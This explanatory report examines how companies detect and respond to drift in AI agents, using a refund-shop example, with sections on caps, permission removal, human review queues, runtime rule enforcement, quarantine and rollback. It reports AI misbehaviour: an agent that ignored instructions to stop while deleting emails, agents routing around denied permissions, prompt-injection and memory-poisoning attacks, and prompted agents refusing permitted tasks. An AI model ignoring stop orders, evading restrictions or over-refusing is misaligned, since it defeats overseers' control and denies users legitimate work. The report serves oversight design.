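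The same cap would not stop the drift in the shop example. Bad refunds would rise from £4,000 to £12,000 a day, but the agent would still issue 10,000 refunds averaging £40, so the daily total would stay the same. A cap limits the worst possible loss without needing a monitor, but it can fail to stop a change in who receives the money.

The shop could also cap single refunds at £100 and send larger ones to a clerk. If one refund in ten exceeds £100, the shop would need nine clerks. The agent might get around the cap by splitting a £150 refund into two payments, so the shop should also cap the total per order and per customer.

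### Removing tools and write access

Restricting permissions limits what the agent can do, however many requests it receives. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a governance framework, includes read-only and search-only modes for an agent that behaves abnormally. In its example, a hospital agent that tries to open the records of patients outside a clinician's care can no longer make new queries, but can still summarise the charts it has permission to use.

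The shop could take away the payment tool and let the agent keep looking up orders and drafting decisions. The restriction takes effect at the next tool call but can't reverse a payment the agent has already sent. Customers get a quick reply but wait for their money, and a drifted agent may promise refunds that a clerk later refuses. The reply should therefore make clear that a person still has to decide.

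The table compares the responses after drift to 3%. It assumes that clerks catch every bad refund and that drift affects large and small refunds equally.

| Response | Bad refunds paid per day | Valid refunds delayed per day | Clerks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Throttle to a tenth | 30 | 8,730 | 0 |
| Daily cap of £440,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Clerk approves refunds over £100 | 270 | 970 | 9 |
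| Remove the payment tool | 0 | 9,700 | 84 |

Removing write access works only if the gateway can identify which tools can change something. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a proxy in which a language model uses tools' names and descriptions to sort them by consequence, such as spending money or deleting data. When Yan simulated a ban on each type of action, the proxy let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model made many of its mistakes with high confidence. A company with a dozen tools would do better to label them by hand.

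An agent may also look for another way to finish its task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to do this after a user denies a request. If the shop's agent lost the payment tool but could still issue store credit, it might offer that instead. Wang and colleagues add that an agent may have passed its permissions to other agents, so a restriction has to cover those agents too. They also recommend explaining the restriction to the agent in terms it can use, since it may otherwise repeat the failed step.

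### Containment ladders

Khan and colleagues arrange the responses from mildest to most severe in a containment ladder: throttling individual tool calls, pausing the agent, isolating it from sensitive resources and, in critical cases, activating an irreversible kill switch. The order doesn't suit every system. For example, isolating the shop's agent from the payment tool would be milder than pausing it, because the agent could still answer questions.

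Under the framework, companies should also set a maximum time for halting an agent and a minimum probability of meeting that limit. In the hospital example, the agent must halt within 200 milliseconds of an unauthorised attempt to open records, at least 99.9% of the time. A person can't react that fast, so software would have to make the decision. The target would add little for gradual drift, because the shop's fastest rule takes 81 minutes to detect the problem.

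Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups. Its report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes monitors that respond to an anomaly by halting the agent or escalating to a person. Such controls are needed more when the agent's actions have higher stakes or are harder to reverse, and when its design gives it more freedom. The refund agent has only a few fixed tools, which limits its freedom, but the report classes financial transactions as irreversible.

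Engineers can also have the agent retry a failed step. This may correct a random error, but an agent that follows an outdated return policy will probably make the same mistake again. AWS warns that retries without an automatic cutoff add load to a system that is already struggling.

Neither scheme has evidence from live use. Khan and colleagues set out a validation plan with 50 to 100 test scenarios but report no results. Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change* calls its report the first publication from work on a monitoring framework still in development. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that no mature infrastructure yet exists for monitoring agents at scale. Srikumar also co-wrote the failure-detection report.

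Some of the components exist. AWS's guidance describes alarms that combine signals from several stages of an agent's work and automatically switch the agent to a reduced mode. The guidance places this at the fourth of five maturity levels. At the first level, staff activate the reduced mode by hand, if at all.

### When a drift alert sends more cases to reviewers

Few companies can spare 84 clerks, so most have to choose which cases people see. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the software refuses actions on one list, allows actions on another and sends everything else to a person. The lists depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. A drift alert can trigger tighter rules within seconds, but hiring more reviewers takes much longer.

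Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, analyse this problem with queueing theory. In their model, tasks arrive at random and the AI system gives each one a risk score s. Tasks with scores above a threshold join a queue for m reviewers, who each complete μ tasks per unit of time on average. The system also moves at random between stable and drifted states. In a drifted state, the same risk score means a higher expected cost of error. The best policy sends a task to a reviewer when

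c_auto(s, θ) ≥ c_h + ΔV(q, θ)

The left side is the expected cost of letting the AI decide the task in drift state θ. On the right, c_h is the cost of the review, and ΔV is the future cost of adding one more task to a queue of q tasks.

As the queue grows, ΔV rises and the threshold should rise with it, so that reviewers see only the riskiest tasks. Drift pushes the threshold down because it makes leaving tasks to the AI riskier. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold should fall during drift only if the added risk of error is at least as large as the added burden of congestion. This condition may not hold if drift lasts long enough to fill the queue.

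The model also shows when no threshold will work. Let λ_min(θ) be the rate at which tasks must go to reviewers in state θ to keep errors within the company's limit, and let π_θ be the share of time the system spends in that state. The required capacity is

Λ_req = Σ π_θ · λ_min(θ)

If Λ_req is below mμ, the total capacity of the reviewers, the company can meet its limit with a queue of finite average length. If it is above mμ, either the queue grows without end or the company lets the AI decide cases it considers too risky. Wang and Rachev conclude that the company must then hire more reviewers or turn away some of the work.

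Suppose the shop sends clerks 500 refunds on a normal day and 2,000 on a day with drift, and drift affects one day in ten. The required capacity is 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 2,000, or 650 a day. Five clerks can check only 600, so they would never catch up in the long run. A sixth would raise capacity to 720, which is above the required 650.

Six clerks would still be far too few during the drift. Ten days of drift would create a backlog of 12,800 refunds, and the last customer to join the queue would wait almost 18 days. Clearing the backlog would take 58 days after the drift ended. The boundary uses a long-run average, so it gives the minimum permanent staff, not the number the shop needs after an alert.

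To review 2,000 refunds a day, the shop would need 17 clerks, most of whom would have to come from other teams. It could also combine review with a throttle. If clerks must check a fifth of all refunds, six clerks can keep up with 3,600 requests a day, so limiting the agent to that number would stop the review queue from growing.

Wang and Rachev tested their policy only in simulation, with 10 tasks a minute and five reviewers. The severe error rate was 2.54% when the policy responded to both drift and queue length, and 4.65% when it responded only to queue length. Responding to both lowered the total cost by just 3.5%.

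The paper also reports a 55% saving over a fixed threshold, but that comparison deserves little weight because the fixed threshold barely used the reviewers. It left them an average of only 0.22 tasks, which implies that it sent them less than 3% of the work. Five reviewers handling 1.2 tasks a minute each could have taken up to 60%. (The paper gives their combined capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, but 5 × 1.2 is 6.) If the published costs are per minute, a fixed threshold that sent half the tasks to reviewers would have cost about 22, less than the 26 reported for the supposedly optimal policy.

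### Approval fatigue

The model assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, however long the queue, but Yan's main experiment suggests that they do. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve or reject every action approved 40.3% of those seven. One of the seven was a permanent deletion, which 35% of these participants allowed.

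In a second group, a language model reviewed the actions first and passed on only ten, including all seven that went too far, but participants still approved 46.1% of those seven. People in a third group wrote rules in advance, but they mostly told the assistant to ask them each time, and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions it asked about. The simulation was scripted and involved no real money, so trained clerks might do better. But participants who approved every action spent only about 142 seconds on the task, so a long day of repetitive work can't explain their mistakes.

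Repeated prompts probably make people's reviews worse. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the users had turned on automatic approval, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session.

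In 31 of the 105 reports (some of which also involved automatic approval), the prompts gave users too little information, for example by showing a command without its effect on their files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the broader point that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A clerk who sees only "refund £80" can't tell whether the return window has closed or whether the customer has already had a refund for the item. The request should show the purchase date, earlier refunds and the relevant policy, even if each check takes longer.

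Sometimes a person can't stop the agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 agent failures and found 60 in which the problem was visible but nobody had time to stop the action. In another 42, an attempt to stop the agent or hand the task to a person failed. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her emails and ignored her instructions to stop. The approval step therefore has to be at the gateway, where the agent can't skip it.

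The best way to reduce fatigue is to ask people about fewer things. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Code showed 84% fewer prompts when it could act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its actions can affect. A sandbox wouldn't help with refunds, because they take effect outside the shop's systems, but the shop could approve small refunds automatically and have its clerks review only the larger ones.

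It should also test the clerks by mixing known bad refunds into their queue. If the clerks approved 40.3% of bad refunds, the rate at which Yan's participants approved excessive actions, holding every refund for review would still let through 121 bad ones a day, compared with 100 a day from the healthy agent without review.

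## Blocking actions and stopping the system

If clerks approve four of every ten bad refunds, the shop has good reason to let software refuse some refunds outright. But software has to block refunds individually, and drift is only visible across many of them. When the rate of bad refunds rises from 1% to 3%, 97% of the agent's proposals are still valid, and the agent made the same mistakes before it drifted, only less often. The drift score shows that about 200 more refunds a day are wrong, but not which ones.

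The shop can bridge this gap by tightening the rules for each refund after a breach, or by quarantining the agent, which means cutting it off from all live work.

### Tightening the rules after a breach

The gateway should run some checks before every payment from the first day, without waiting for a breach. One example is whether a return window has closed, which software can establish at once. The monitor should still count the proposals the gateway refuses. Otherwise the blocks would hide the drift, because an agent that proposed three times as many bad refunds would look as accurate as before.

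Other violations take judgement, such as whether the customer has worn a returned coat. Suppose all the shop's bad refunds are of this kind. No rule can pick them out, but a missing tracking number is a warning sign, because 80% of bad refunds lack one, compared with 4% of valid ones. On a normal day, holding every refund without a tracking number would stop 80 bad refunds and 396 valid ones, or about five valid refunds for each bad one. If drift raised the share of bad refunds to 3%, the same rule would stop 240 bad refunds and 388 valid ones, or about 1.6 valid refunds for each bad one, and six clerks could review all 628.

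The rule is no more accurate after the drift, but there are more bad refunds for it to catch, so it makes sense for a breach to switch it on. The benefit depends on the new mistakes resembling the old ones. If the agent had started to approve worn coats that came back by tracked post, the rule would catch few of them.

### From a proposed call to a verdict

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language for writing such rules. The shop's rule would look like this:

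```
rule @hold_untracked_refund
trigger
    refund
check
    !has_tracking_number
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that starts the check, here a call to the refund tool. The check is a list of short functions that return true or false, and the rule applies only if all of them return true. The last part sets the response, for which AgentSpec has four options: stop the task, ask a person, run a prescribed action, or tell the model it has broken a rule and have it plan again. Replanning is a weak response to drift because it relies on the model whose behaviour has changed.

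Some violations only show up in the order of events. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system built to catch these. One example rule requires approval before any refund and caps the refund at $42. Suppose somebody has approved a refund and the agent proposes to pay $50. ContrAgent intercepts the call before the payment tool runs and tests each condition in the rule. It finds that the agent is calling the refund tool, that approval has occurred, and that the amount exceeds $42. It then updates a compact record of how far the session has progressed under each rule. No later action could undo the violation if the agent paid $50, so ContrAgent rejects the call and removes it from the session's history.

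When a call breaks a rule, ContrAgent blocks it by default, but some rules have it substitute a safe alternative or escalate to a person instead. In each case, it sends the model the rule's identifier and a short explanation, for example that the agent must check the policy before issuing a refund. The agent can then correct course.

Each ContrAgent rule is a contract that pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee about the agent's conduct. For example, the shop could assume that its order-lookup tool provides a purchase date and require the agent to refuse late returns. If the tool provided no date, ContrAgent would report a failed assumption, and the engineers would know to check the tool.

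They would get no such report if the tool returned a delivery date in the field for purchase dates. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) compares tools with approved descriptions of their inputs and access, but Gupta says this kind of change in meaning still needs testing. On 45 synthetic cases, the software detected all 35 faults and blocked none of the ten safe calls. But it only returns a verdict, and Gupta notes that a host program must enforce it.

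### How well per-action blocking works

AgentSpec's largest test used 750 risky coding instructions in 25 categories, with rules that the researchers wrote by hand from descriptions of the risks. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. AgentSpec claims over 90%, which fits if one leaves out two categories in which the agent wrote harmless code instead of following the instruction. The researchers also judged 17% of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. Because all 750 instructions were risky, the test gives little evidence of how often the rules would interrupt ordinary work.

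Another test, with a simulated household robot, included both safe and hazardous tasks. Without AgentSpec, the robot carried out hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, up to 79% of the time, depending on the category. With AgentSpec, it carried out none, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In a third test, six rules kept a simulated self-driving car within the law in all eight scenarios. Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds. These times exclude any wait for a person to answer.

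Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the AgentSpec rules. These caught 87% of the risky code, but one of the robot rules banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant. A shop that generated rules this way should test them on valid refunds before letting them block anything.

ContrAgent's main test used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields, such as banking and hotels, each with an explicit operating procedure. The tasks include both requests that the procedure permits and requests that it forbids. The table gives averages for 40 tasks in each field, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

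| Setup | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Extra time per task (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | n/a |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The agent with the procedure in its prompt refused many tasks it should have completed, and it refused more as the number of rules grew. With ten or more rules, it completed only 18% of permitted tasks. When the researchers switched to a weaker model, the prompted agent's score on forbidden tasks fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. This is the best evidence for using blocks against drift, because the protection survived a change of model.

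The 98% is probably optimistic for a real company. The researchers compiled their rules from SOPBench's own structured procedures, while most companies would have to start from a policy written in prose. When the researchers replayed 5,435 recorded violations through the same rules, ContrAgent caught only 75%, which they attribute to gaps in the rules. It wrongly blocked under 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models in the recordings. Two of the three researchers also work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software.

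Xiao and colleagues also tested ContrAgent against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that an agent reads. They replayed recorded attacks on 22 models and found that ContrAgent would have cut the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. The checks took 0.16 milliseconds per call. However, a replay can't show what an agent would have tried after a block. Most of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call, such as those that changed only the agent's written reply.

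### Which rules suit a block

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, gives four conditions for enforcing a rule while the agent runs:

1. The software can observe the event before it happens.
2. The rule is definite enough to give a clear answer.
3. The business can tolerate the interruption.
4. A later review would come too late.

A cap on the size of a refund meets all four conditions. A rule that depends on whether a customer will post the parcel back fails the observability condition, and a policy of treating loyal customers generously isn't definite enough. A badly worded email can usually wait for a later review. Koch applies the same conditions to a purchasing agent, where a list of approved suppliers and a €5,000 limit on purchases without human approval are good candidates for blocking, but a requirement to rank suppliers fairly needs audits and human judgement.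 The conditions are a design aid, and nobody has yet validated them in live systems.

Many written rules fail the third condition. ContrAgent scored recorded customer-service runs against the written policies and found that 97–99% of the successful runs by one model, Claude 3.7, broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Software can easily check that rule, but blocking every breach would have interrupted almost all of those runs.

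Koch's conditions draw on older work on enforceable security policies. According to Xiao and colleagues' summary of Schneider's classic result from 2000, a monitor can enforce a safety property by halting a run at the first action that violates it. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, so any violation occurs at an identifiable point. "Never refund more than £100" is a safety property, but "Confirm every refund by email" isn't, because the agent could still send the email later. ContrAgent handles such duties by reminding the agent at the end of the session and recording a failure if it still doesn't act.

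The distinction also explains why a drift rule needs a window. "Keep the long-run rate of bad refunds below 1%" is not a safety property, since an agent at 3% today could still bring its average down. "Make no more than 10 violations in any 500 proposals" is one, because an eleventh violation within 500 proposals breaks the rule whatever the agent does later. A monitor that can recognise violations as they happen could halt the agent at the eleventh, but the first ten would already have gone through.

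### A bound that depends on recovery

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, tries to limit drift itself. His contracts contain hard rules, which the agent must never break, and soft rules, which it may break if it recovers within a set number of steps. Recovery means corrective action, such as prompting the model again with the names of the rules it broke. He models the drift score D over time as

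dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

where α is the speed at which the agent drifts without correction, γ is the strength of the correction, and σ dW is random noise. The correction grows in proportion to the drift. When D reaches α/γ the two forces cancel, so the score settles around that value. If α is 0.02 per turn and γ is 0.2, it settles around 0.1.

The bound follows from the assumption about recovery. Any positive γ gives a stable average in this model, so the theorem shows where drift would settle if correction worked this way, but it doesn't show that correction does work this way. If corrections succeeded only 17% of the time and γ fell in proportion, to 0.034, the score would settle around 0.59 instead of 0.1, and it would take 20 turns to get halfway there instead of 3.5. If γ is no larger than α, the bound is 1 or more, which places no limit on a score that can't exceed 1 anyway. If correction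 stops working, the model has no settling point and drift accumulates.

In sessions of 12 turns with a simulated financial adviser, the recovery success rate was 100% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and 17% for Mistral Large 3. But Claude Opus 4.6 had a higher average drift score than Llama (0.180 against 0.069), so the success rate is a poor guide to how much an agent drifts. GPT-5.2's score stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then doubled to 0.169 by the twelfth, so it doesn't seem to have settled. Bhardwaj computed no drift score for the sessions without contracts, so the experiment can't show that contracts reduced drift.

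Bhardwaj's main experiment compared 210 six-turn sessions with contracts and 210 without, across seven models. A language model judged both sets against the same rules and found an average of 6.15 soft violations per session with contracts and 0.10 without. Bhardwaj argues that contracts make violations visible, but this can't explain the gap if the judge applied the same rules to both sets. Either the contracts made the agents worse at following the soft rules, or the judge treated the two sets differently.

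The experiments also don't test blocking, because the software only logged violations of hard rules. However, the contract contained words such as "prohibited", and the standard content filter on Microsoft's Azure, which hosted the models, blocked 40–60% of legitimate sessions until Bhardwaj chose a less strict setting. A company that adds its own rules to a hosted model should therefore test them together with the host's filters.

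In February 2026, Bhardwaj described the method as patent pending and withheld implementation details, which makes the results hard for others to check. A follow-up, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), takes the framework as given and studies several such agents working together.

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* warns against another kind of recovery, in which software relaxes its own threshold after a violation. An attacker could trigger violations on purpose until the threshold was too loose to stop anything. Bhardwaj's corrective prompts don't relax a threshold, but the warning applies to any organization that lets its monitor adjust its own limits.

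### Stopping an agent, an account or a model

If tighter rules don't help, the shop can quarantine the agent. The shop should first withdraw the agent's payment credentials so that the agent can't bypass the gateway, then stop new requests and deal with the tasks already under way, including any the agent has passed to other agents.

The gateway can refuse the agent's next tool call, but it may not be able to interrupt the model in the middle of a reply. *Agent Contracts* (2026) notes that halting an agent mid-execution would require support in the model provider's interface. This limit matters little for refunds, because a reply alone cannot move money.

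A stop can also cover a customer's whole account or the model itself.

| What stops | Who can stop it | What else stops with it |
|---|---|---|
| The refund agent | The shop or the gateway's operator | Nothing, if other agents don't depend on it |
| The shop's account | The model vendor | The shop's other services on that account, such as product search |
| The model | The model vendor | The work of every customer that uses it |

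Stopping more of a system requires stronger evidence. Suppose a vendor's update harms 100 of its 5,000 business customers. Withdrawing the model would protect those 100 but interrupt 4,900 services that work. The vendor may not know which 100 are being harmed. A full withdrawal makes sense when a fault is severe and affects everyone, as when a safety filter breaks. Stopping one agent is enough if bad refunds rise at one shop.

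Account-level stops can also hit the wrong customers, as happened to some Codex users in June 2026. A shop couldn't reverse such a mistake itself, but it can release an agent it stopped on its own as soon as it finds that the alarm was false.

### Work left half done

A sudden stop can interrupt a task between two steps that belong together. If the agent has paid a refund but not yet recorded it, a clerk might see an open request and pay again. The customer may also never get a confirmation. After a shutdown, clerks could work through ContrAgent's list of unfulfilled duties.

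For short tasks, it is usually best to refuse new requests and let the current ones finish. If each refund takes 30 seconds, the agent has only three or four in progress at any time. Even if 3% of refunds are bad, letting them finish would cost the shop about £4 on average. Letting tasks finish would be the wrong choice if the agent were sending customer data to a stranger, since the next step might do the damage.

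The payment service can prevent duplicates by giving each refund a unique reference and ignoring a second request with the same reference. Longer tasks need planned stopping points. An agent that spends six hours moving customer records between databases should finish one batch and record its progress before it starts the next, so that a stop never leaves a batch split between the databases.

Blocking a single action can also leave work unfinished. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, the agent sometimes gave up after ContrAgent rejected a call, although it could have tried again. The share of permitted tasks it completed fell from 90% to 83%.

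### When the enforcement layer itself fails

The shop also has to decide what the gateway should do when the service that checks refunds goes down. It can fail open and pay refunds unchecked, or fail closed and pay none.

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* favours restriction because a person can reverse a wrong block, even though it causes problems, while a wrong approval causes few at first but may do permanent harm, as when fraudsters receive the money. This is a good argument for payments and for sending out private data, but it is weaker where a delay does the permanent harm. For example, a hospital agent that warns staff about dangerous drug combinations should keep working if its usage checker fails, because a late warning may be useless.

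Whether the shop should fail closed depends on whether the agent is drifting. The agent proposes 417 refunds an hour, averaging £40. If a healthy agent ran unchecked for an hour, the shop would pay about four bad refunds, worth £167. Failing closed would prevent those but make 413 honest customers wait. If the agent had drifted until 3% of its proposed refunds were bad, the unchecked hour would cost £500, and nobody could be sure that the drift wasn't getting worse.

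A sensible rule would be to fail open for small refunds in normal times and fail closed after a breach. The gateway would have to store the latest instruction locally, so that it still blocks refunds after a breach when it can't reach the decision point. It would also need a local spending cap, because otherwise a fraudster could get unlimited unchecked refunds by overloading the checking service.

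### When stopping costs more than the drift

Once drift has raised the share of bad refunds to 3%, the shop loses £12,000 a day to them. Quarantining the agent without a replacement would save that money but delay 9,700 valid refunds a day. If each delay cost the shop more than £1.24 on average, in complaints and lost customers, the quarantine would cost more than the drift.

Replacing the agent with 84 clerks at £120 a day each would cost £10,080, which would be just worthwhile if the clerks caught every bad refund. If they missed 40.3%, as Yan's participants did with excessive actions, they would save about £7,160 and the shop would lose money on the quarantine. Holding only the refunds without tracking numbers would take six clerks, cost £720 a day and prevent up to £9,600 in bad refunds. For this kind of drift, the tighter rule is clearly better than a shutdown.

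By contrast, the shop should stop the agent at once if the problem is the misplaced decimal point. Without a spending cap, that error would cost the shop about £1.7 million an hour.

An automatic shutdown also delays refunds when the alarm is false. If each false alarm takes two hours to clear, 833 refunds have to wait. The single-window rule, with a false alarm every 3.8 days, would delay about 80,000 refunds a year, compared with about 1,050 under the two-window rule.

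## Rolling back and switching models

Quarantining the refund agent stops new bad refunds, but the shop still has to resume refunds. The quickest way is often a rollback, which means restoring an earlier state that worked. If that state is gone or has the same fault, the shop needs a fallback, such as another model, a simpler system or its clerks.

### What the shop can restore

A drifted agent may leave four things to restore, and a different party may hold the earlier copy of each.

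| What to restore | Who holds the earlier copy | What can make restoration impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor, unless the shop runs open weights itself | The vendor has retired the version |
| Configuration (prompts, tools, filters) | Whoever wrote it: the shop, the gateway's operator or a supplier | Nobody saved the old settings |
| Memory | Whoever runs the agent's memory store | No snapshot predates the drift |
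| Effects outside the system | Nobody | The payment has gone, or somebody has read the email |

Vendors and platforms retire models quickly. On 31 July, GitHub (2026) gave a month's notice that it would remove six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, from its coding assistant, Copilot, and suggested Opus 4.7, 4.8 or 5 instead. A team that moved to Opus 5 and found a fault in September could roll back to Opus 4.8, but not to Opus 4.6, which it had originally approved. Even when the old weights are still available, they run with the vendor's current filters, so the team should test a restored version before sending it live requests.

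Configuration is easier to restore because the shop can keep its own copies. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* recommends a versioned store for prompts, filter settings and tool permissions, with sign-off for every change in production. But an old file may also contain outdated policy. If the shop cut its return window from 60 days to 30 last week, restoring last month's prompt would bring back the 60-day window, and the agent would approve late returns. Keeping the return policy in a separate file avoids this.

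### Staged release with automatic rollback

When the shop plans a change itself, it can arrange the rollback in advance. In a staged release, the gateway sends a small share of requests to the new version and the rest to the old one. A monitor compares the two, and if the new version does worse by a set margin, the gateway sends all requests back to the old one. The old version never stopped running, so rolling back only requires changing a routing setting.

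*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (Fareed, 2026) adds two stages before any customer is affected. Engineers first replay old logs, then use shadow mode, in which the new process handles live requests but the software discards its results. The new process's share of live traffic then rises from 1% to 5%, 25% and finally 100%.

Suppose the shop gives a new version 5% of its traffic, or 500 proposals a day, and reverses the release if the new version's rate of bad refunds is more than one percentage point above the old version's. If the new version breaks policy 3% of the time and the old one 1%, the rule has about a 91% chance of catching it on the first day. If the new version is as good as the old one, the rule has about a 2% chance of reversing it by mistake.

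Limiting a new version to a small share of traffic reduces some losses but not others. The single-window rule lets through about 11 extra bad refunds on average before it detects drift to 3%, whether that takes 81 minutes at full traffic or 27 hours at 5%. The small share does reduce losses from errors that take longer to discover. If the new version approves extra refunds for parcels that never arrive, and the shop finds out after 14 days, a full release would have paid 2,800 of them and a 5% release 140. It also limits sudden, severe errors, such as the misplaced decimal point, which would cost £1.7 million an hour at full traffic but about £83,000 an hour at 5%.

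The shop should therefore keep the share small for at least as long as its slowest errors take to appear. It can't do this when the vendor changes the model without changing its identifier, because the change may reach all of the shop's traffic at once.

### When the old version makes the same mistakes

Rolling back doesn't help if the drift came from a change in the requests. When customers return gifts without receipts in January, last month's model may handle those returns as badly as this month's. A fixed threshold of 2% would then fire on 88.5% of the new version's windows, and the shop would reverse a release that hadn't caused the problem. The comparison rule would fire only about 10% of the time, because the old version's rate would have risen too.

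If no staged release is under way, the shop can run its latest 500 requests through both the old and new versions of the model with a dummy payment tool. If the old version makes as many mistakes as the new one, the shop should keep the new version and change the agent's instructions, or send returns without receipts to a clerk.

The shop could also wrongly conclude that a rollback worked. If it restored the old model in the last week of January, the rate would fall anyway as gift returns declined. Leaving 5% of requests on the new version would reveal this, because the rate would fall for those requests too.

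### Memory written during the drift

Restoring the model also doesn't change the agent's memory. Suppose the agent keeps notes on past decisions, and during the drift it recorded that loyal customers don't need a receipt. The restored model reads the note in its next session and keeps approving the same bad refunds.

Deleting the original bad note may not be enough. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that a rollback has to cover everything the agent derived from bad content, including summaries, learned skills and files shared with other agents, since any of these can bring the content back. This is an inference from attacks in which planted memories lay dormant before taking effect, and the survey acknowledges that those attacks don't prove the requirement.

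The simplest remedy is to restore the agent's whole memory to its state before the drift. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called ChronoMem that does this from snapshots. But the shop would lose every useful note written since. If the agent writes one note per refund and the drift lasted ten days, the shop would discard 100,000 notes to get rid of the 3,000 or so that came from bad refunds.

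Removing only the bad notes is hard because they can look like ordinary ones. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for agent memory, describes a test in which researchers planted 30 harmful entries in a memory store and tried to clean it. The score combined the share of harmful entries removed, the share of useful ones kept and whether the harm came back. Doing nothing and wiping the store both scored zero. A set of content detectors scored 0.036 out of 1 because they checked for signs of an attack or leaked passwords, and the planted entries were plausible false statements.

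Some harmful instructions were in otherwise legitimate records. No automatic method removed any of these instructions without destroying the useful facts, so memorywire sets these records aside for a person to review. The entries came from a simulated attacker, but a drifted agent's notes would probably be at least as hard to spot, since they would come from a trusted source and describe real refunds.

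The job is easier if each note records its date, the agent's version and the refund it came from, because the shop can then start with the notes from refunds that clerks later found to be wrong. The memory-security survey also describes a method that traces which actions relied on a faulty memory and reruns only those.

The shop then has to check that the repair worked. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for testing such repairs, compares the stored memory before and after the repair. For a full pass, the harmful content must be gone and the useful content must remain in some form. The benchmark doesn't count the agent's claim to have deleted something, and it can't inspect hidden caches.

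A successful memory rollback can still cause new errors. *DART* (2026) distinguishes a rollback that is mechanically possible from one that is semantically valid, meaning the restored state still makes sense. If the shop restored yesterday's memory, the agent would lose its record of the refunds it paid this morning and might pay them again.

### Reversing actions in the outside world

A shop can't undo a refund by restoring a saved copy of an earlier state once the money has reached the customer's bank. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state between sessions, found that only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed offered any rollback mechanism. It recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it, so that the company knows which actions to correct when a record turns out to be wrong.

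The usual remedy is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as cancelling a booked flight. The idea comes from database research in the 1980s, which divided long transactions, called sagas, into small steps and paired each step with an action to undo it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance whether each action can be compensated fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for those that can't be. The shop can take back all of a store credit that hasn't been spent, but only part of one that is half spent. It can't reliably compensate for a bank transfer, because it can only ask the customer to send the money back.

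To roll back a step, software has to know which action undoes it. *SagaLLM* (2025) saves each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning so that a later undo action has the details it needs. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues object in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the right undo action, which the model may get wrong. RAC looks for the undo action first in the tools' own descriptions, then in definitions from developers, and asks a model only if neither provides one.

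RAC records every tool call in a log. If a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally undoes logged actions, reversing later ones before the earlier ones they depended on. Perera and colleagues report that on complex problems RAC used at most two-thirds of the time and tokens that recovery by a language model needed, and sometimes an eighth or less. But if RAC finds no way to undo a call, it treats the call as having had no side effects. This is wrong for a tool that sends emails, so the shop should make RAC stop and alert a clerk instead.

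Recovery can also repeat an action by mistake. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) ran each task twice, once normally and once with a fault in which the remote system carried out the action but the agent never received confirmation. Agents built on two small open-weight models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. In the tasks they could normally complete, they recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time. Simply retrying the call duplicated the action in 53.3% of trials, for example by charging for the same subscription twice.

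Attaching a unique reference to each action eliminated duplicates in the three workflows whose servers checked the references. Most of the 12 servers didn't check them, so the share of trials with duplicates across all workflows fell only to 45.4%. UndoBench tests sudden faults rather than drift, but the shop would face the same problem if it rolled back the agent and reran its unfinished refunds through a payment service that didn't check references.

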